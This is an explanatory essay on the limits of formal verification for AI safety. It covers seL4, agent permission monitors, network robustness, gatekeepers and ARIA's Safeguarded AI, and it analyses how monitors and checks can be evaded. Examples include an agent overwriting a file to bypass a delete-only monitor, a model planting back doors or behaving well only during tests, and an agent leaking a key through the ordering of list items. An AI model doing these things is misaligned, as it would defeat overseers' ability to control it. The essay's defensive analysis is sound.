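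A property must meet three conditions before a program can check it. We must be able to state it without relying on an undefined human judgement, such as whether a reply is "harmful". We must have a formal model of what it describes, such as a program, a neural network or a busy street. And the check must be feasible on real computers. Whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, for example, meets the first two conditions, but no computer can search the whole game.

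### Code and permitted actions

Properties of ordinary code do well on all three tests. A programming language has exact rules, so it is fairly clear what a formal model of a program should contain. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. This definition is the same for a web browser and a heart monitor, so nobody has to work out what each program is for. Functional correctness, which means that a program's results always match its specification, takes more work because each program needs its own specification, and the sorting example showed how easy it is to get a specification wrong.

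The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processor time. (A proof assistant's kernel is unrelated.) Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for the version that runs on 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. Confidentiality means that applications running on the kernel can't learn information without authorisation. Earlier proofs covered functional correctness, as well as integrity, the property that applications can't change each other's data without authorisation. All of these proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works correctly, and the proof about how the system starts up was still in progress.

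Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs. Let $p$ be the public input to a program and $s$ and $s'$ two possible values of a secret. In its simplest form, the requirement is

$$\text{for all } p, s, s':\quad \mathrm{visible}(p,s) = \mathrm{visible}(p,s')$$

An outsider who sees the same thing whatever the secret is can't learn anything about the secret. But the formal model has to include everything the outsider can see. If it leaves out timing, a program that answers more slowly when the secret is 1 can pass the check and still leak the secret.

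The rule is also too strict for many useful programs. An AI agent that publishes the average salary in a department reveals something about the individual salaries. A person has to decide how much it may reveal, but a program can then enforce that decision.

Access rights are probably the most useful of these properties for supervising AI agents. A company can require that an agent never delete a file unless a user has granted permission for that file. A monitor between the agent and the computer can then check every command and block those that break the rule. This works without predicting or explaining the agent's behavior, but the monitor has to cover every way to get the same result. If it checks only the delete command, the agent can still destroy a file by writing a short script that overwrites it with blanks. Enforcing the rule in the operating system is safer because every change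 to a file has to pass through it, and a verified kernel like seL4 helps with this.

Security specialists take this kind of work seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

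Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) is a public discussion page on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Securing that infrastructure is a much narrower goal than proving that a model is aligned, but it could pass all three tests.

Even so, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of this work, warns that verifying one component doesn't secure the rest of the system. The essay also gives a reason to verify components anyway, quoting a researcher who studies how to control untrusted AI: "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard tool for logging in to another computer, and a flaw in it could let an AI system or a human attacker get around many other precautions.

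### A neural network's inputs and outputs

A trained network is also a precise mathematical object, so there is no difficulty about a formal model. The usual property to verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For a network $f$, an input $x_0$ and a largest allowed change $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

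The bars stand for the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel.

A tiny network shows how a verifier can prove this for infinitely many inputs at once. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b) - 1$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. A positive output means "yes". For the input $(1, 0.5)$ the output is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so the answer is yes.

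Now let each input change by up to 0.1. Then $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible value of $2a - b$ is $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$ and the largest is $2.2 - 0.4 = 1.8$. These are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The answer is yes for every input in the range. With changes of up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest possible output is

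$$2(1 - \varepsilon) - (0.5 + \varepsilon) - 1 = 0.5 - 3\varepsilon$$

which is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6.

In larger networks, this method often gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, and the output is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$. The output is always 0.1, but if $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval method treats the two units as if they varied independently and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. The verifier then can't confirm that the output is positive. It is still sound, because it never confirms anything false, but it isn't complete.

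A verifier can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0, and once the verifier fixes which happens at every unit, the network becomes a linear formula. But 50 undecided units allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Practical verifiers therefore compute tighter ranges first and split only where they have to.

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, gives a rough idea of how large a network these tools can handle. Many of its problems involve image classifiers with up to a few million parameters. A particularly large one, from 2022, used VGG-16, which has about 138 million. LongCat-Flash-Prover, the language model that learned to fake Lean proofs, has about 4,000 times as many. Verifiers have improved since 2022, but nobody is close to proving general properties of a model that size.

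Verification works best for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other plane. One property was that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of situations, whereas local robustness covers only inputs near a given one.

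Local robustness is a weak property in other ways. A classifier that labels every image a stop sign is perfectly robust. The stickers that made a vision system misread a stop sign changed a few patches of the image greatly, so a proof covering only small changes to each pixel wouldn't have ruled out the error.

Robustness is hard to define formally for language. A useful robustness property would require the model to respond in the same way to requests with the same meaning, but no formal definition of "same meaning" covers ordinary language. Word overlap is not a substitute, because "Delete the backups" and "Don't delete the backups" differ by one word but should get very different responses, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing.

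### Effects on the world

Most of what people want from AI concerns its effects outside the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proofs to these effects with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which might take the form

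$$\text{for every } w \in W:\quad \Pr\nolimits_w(\text{the specification is violated}) \le \delta$$

Here $W$ is a set of world models, because people often don't know which one is right, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable risk.

Suppose that an AI system runs the pump for a 100-litre water tank. Every minute it can add 3 litres or nothing, and people draw off between 0 and 3 litres. If $x_t$ is the level, $u_t$ the amount added and $d_t$ the amount drawn off, the world model is

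$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t - d_t, \qquad u_t \in \{0, 3\}, \qquad 0 \le d_t \le 3$$

The specification requires that the tank's level never exceed 100 litres. A simple program called a gatekeeper blocks the pump whenever the level is above 97 litres and otherwise lets the AI system control the pump. If the level is 97 or below, it can't be above 100 a minute later. If it is above 97, the pump is off and the level can't rise. So a tank that starts at 100 litres or below never exceeds 100 litres, whatever the AI system does, and proving this doesn't require inspecting the AI system.

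But the proof doesn't cover rain falling into an open tank, because the world model doesn't include rain. It also assumes that the gatekeeper gets an accurate reading of the level. If the sensor reads 2 litres too low, the gatekeeper will allow pumping when the real level is 99 litres, and the tank will overflow. An engineer who knows about this possible error can lower the limit to 95 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, where the world model allows for more than will really happen. It works only for errors that someone has anticipated and can bound.

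Their main argument for proofs is that testing can't give strong guarantees. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of mathematical models but weaker evidence for the value of proofs, because bridge engineers also rely on wide safety margins and inspections.

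*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that provably safe infrastructure could block every stage of an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Some stages would be much harder to block this way than others. Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses any order without a valid electronic licence, since this is a rule about access. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, they would need a formal model of what it does in a human body, and no such model exists.

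### Critics and advocates

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* disputes these proposals. It argues that in the physical world people can at best get formal guarantees about rough approximations, over short periods. No drone today comes with a proof that it can't cause harm. The essay accepts that engineers routinely use mathematical models, such as simulations of the forces on a building, but argues that the proposals go far beyond this by promising formal guarantees of safety.

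A proof about a drone would need a model of the wind, the battery, the rotors and the people underneath. It would also need the initial conditions, such as where everyone is and whether a rotor has a hairline crack, and nobody can measure all of these. People are especially hard to model because they react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give one such reaction as a reason to distrust test results, which is that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. This is just as much a problem for a world model built from last year's traffic.

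Omohundro replies that critics misread his argument. He says people should worry about any complex system that has no proof of its safety properties, not that formal verification makes safety easy. He also wants a narrower guarantee than "no harm". He proposes to model systems in tools like Lean and design them so that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break specified safety criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. This is laborious for people, but he expects AI to make it quick and cheap.

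Other replies concern the standard of proof. Engineers have used approximate models to build bridges that stand for a very long time. When someone proves that a design follows the agreed rules, anybody can check the proof, so the public doesn't have to trust an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. This seems an advantage even when the rules are imperfect.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, suggest the weaker goal of proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real environment. In the tank example, this would be a proof that the pump stays off whenever the sensor reads above 97. The proof would still hold if the sensor were wrong, but it would not guarantee that the floor stays dry.

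The advocates have a strong case for software, hardware and access rules, which people can build to match a formal model. Their replies are less convincing for open streets and human bodies. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much there, because we lack an accurate model, and building one requires measurements and experiments.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a gatekeeper provided mathematical guarantees. In a call for proposals, ARIA wrote that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical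 domain".

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme, but Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

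ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that developers had made high-risk models openly available, which the original plan had assumed they might not do. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

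So far the programme has produced mostly theory and models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams, some finished and others still active, working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Together they intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing products with industrial partners. The public plans don't describe a gatekeeper that has controlled a safety-critical physical system.

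ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, not any failure of the mathematics, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was unworkable. But the programme's move towards software is significant, because formal models already exist there and the track record is better. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military programme in which software built on seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

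Much of the work in the revised plan goes into certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the tank example, the certificate is the statement that the level is at most 100, together with the two-line argument that if this is true now, it will still be true a minute later. For a neural network that controls part of a power grid, a learned model could search for a suitable certificate and a small trusted program could check it. Ammann points out that as this gets easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully.

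### Honesty, manipulation and hidden aims

The properties that people most associate with alignment have trouble with the very first requirement, a definition. An honest model asserts only what it believes. This is easy to write in symbols, for every situation $c$ and statement $p$:

$$\mathrm{Asserts}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathrm{Believes}(c,p)$$

A program can't check whether a system asserts only what it believes until somebody defines "asserts" and "believes". Defining "asserts" requires a reliable translation from ordinary language into formal statements. Defining "believes" is harder, because it requires a rule for deriving what a neural network believes from the numbers inside it. Researchers can train another model to guess this, but then the check depends on a learned model again.

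Truthfulness, which means saying what is true rather than what one believes, is a different property from honesty, and a program can check it for subjects like arithmetic or train times. But checking truthfulness doesn't establish honesty, because an honest model can be mistaken and a dishonest one can mislead people with true statements. For example, a car salesman can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that a car passed its inspection, without mentioning that the inspection was three years ago.

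Checking for non-manipulation also requires a formal model of the listener. One might define manipulation as changing a person's decision in a way they would reject if they understood it. To check this, a program would have to predict what the person would have decided without the influence, and whether they would reject the influence if they understood it. People disagree about such cases even when they know the person well. A friend who mentions your children to get you to stop smoking is using your emotions, but few people would call that manipulation.

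For hidden aims, there have been attempts at a general definition. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes one by Worley. Let $U_H(x)$ be how much humanity values an outcome $x$, and $U_A(x)$ how much the AI system values it. The system is aligned if, for all outcomes $x$ and $y$,

$$U_H(x) \le U_H(y) \;\rightarrow\; U_A(x) \le U_A(y)$$

In words, whenever humanity likes $y$ at least as much as $x$, so does the AI system. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes, including human extinction, satisfies this definition, because its $U_A(x)$ always equals $U_A(y)$. This is the same problem as the empty list in the sorting example. The definition is also too strict. If humanity is indifferent between two outcomes, the condition holds in both directions, so the system has to be indifferent too, although Worley wanted to allow it preferences in such cases. Replacing both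 inequality signs with $<$ fixes both problems.

The repaired version still needs $U_H$, and Worley acknowledges that humanity may not have consistent preferences. Suppose three people rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single scale of value can agree with all three majorities. $U_A$ is also a problem because a trained network doesn't come with a list of its values. An observer could try to infer them from the system's choices, but a system that hid its aims would make the choices the observer wanted to see.

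In practice, people use stand-ins that are easier to check. One is consistency between answers. Suppose that a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the chance of strong wind at 60% and the chance of both at 20%. By the rules of probability, the chance of both must be at least

$$0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.3$$

so a program can prove that something is wrong with these answers without knowing anything about the weather. This is useful for catching careless mistakes, and sometimes for catching lies.

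Consistent answers can still be dishonest, though. A model that estimates a 30% chance that a bridge will fail can consistently tell engineers that the chance is 1%, that the bridge is 99% likely to hold, and that there is no need to close it. Rewarding consistency would train the model to give answers that agree with each other, whether or not they are true.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Some people conclude from this that verifying AI is impossible.

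An example shows how the proof works. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that eventually send an e-mail. For any program $P$, they could build a new program that runs $P$ with its e-mail disabled, then sends one e-mail if $P$ finishes. The new program sends an e-mail if and only if $P$ finishes, so the detector could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

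This rules out an alignment detector that accepts any program and always gives the right answer. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 proofs, or a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". Omohundro makes this argument in a reply under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers should design a system so that they can verify it, rather than build it first and then ask whether anyone can.

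A monitor that checks each command as it arrives also avoids the theorem. Nobody can always predict whether an agent will ever try to delete a file, but the monitor only has to recognise the attempt when it happens.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a single reply from a language model. The model has a fixed size, accepts prompts up to a certain length and stops after a certain number of steps, so in principle a computer could try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible prompts of 100,000 pieces, far too many to try in practice. The theorem becomes more relevant for an agent that writes and runs its own programs and can keep going without limit.

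Systems that improve themselves face a related limit. Russell and colleagues point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that similar systems are reliable. An AI system building a successor couldn't simply prove that the successor's reasoning was as trustworthy as its own.

### Checking outputs and checking motives

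The table applies the three tests to the properties above:

| Property | Definition without undefined judgement? | Formal model? | Feasible check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many programs |
| Functional correctness | Yes, once someone writes the specification | Yes | Yes, up to a small operating-system kernel |
| Access rights | Yes, if permissions are explicit | Yes, if the monitor covers every route | Yes, while the system runs |
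| Information flow | Yes for "no leaks", harder for partial disclosure | Yes, except for channels it omits, such as timing | Yes, for some systems |
| Local robustness | Yes for changes in numbers, no for "same meaning" | Yes | Yes for small and some medium-sized networks, no for large language models |
| Physical safety | Partly | Only approximate | Yes, for simple world models |
| Honesty | No, "belief" has no agreed definition | No | Only for stand-ins such as consistency |
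| Non-manipulation | No | No, it would need a model of the listener | No |
| No hidden aims | No | The network, but not its aims | No |

All the properties that do well in the table concern what a system outputs or is allowed to do, while the bottom rows largely concern why it behaves that way. Imagine two language models that have written the same code in every test. One would write good code anywhere, but the other would insert a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, once it was given an important enough project. A program that checks their test outputs has to give both models the same verdict, much as no monitor could tell apart the two worlds in Moya and colleagues' proof.

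For some purposes the motive doesn't matter. If a verifier checks every program before anyone uses it, and the specification excludes back doors, the second model can't get one through. Proofs have an advantage over tests here because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, whereas a proof that covers all inputs also covers the system's behaviour outside the test.

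Motives matter when the specification leaves the model a choice. Suppose an agent with access to secret data is allowed to publish a list of ten product names in any order. The names have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, so the agent can hide nearly 22 bits of information in the order it chooses. Six lists are enough to leak a 128-bit cryptographic key, and a checker that only verifies the names will accept them all. Requiring alphabetical order would prevent this. No similar rule can determine the wording of a page of legal advice, where thousands of different replies are acceptable and a model could favour the ones that serve some other purpose.

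A model's motives also matter when it helps to write the specification. Ammann's plan assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but she lists how much they can help as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable they are. If an agent with a hidden aim drafts the rules for the list of products, it can leave out the line about alphabetical order. Every later proof would still be valid, and a reviewer would have to notice that a line was missing, even though most people would never think to ask for it.
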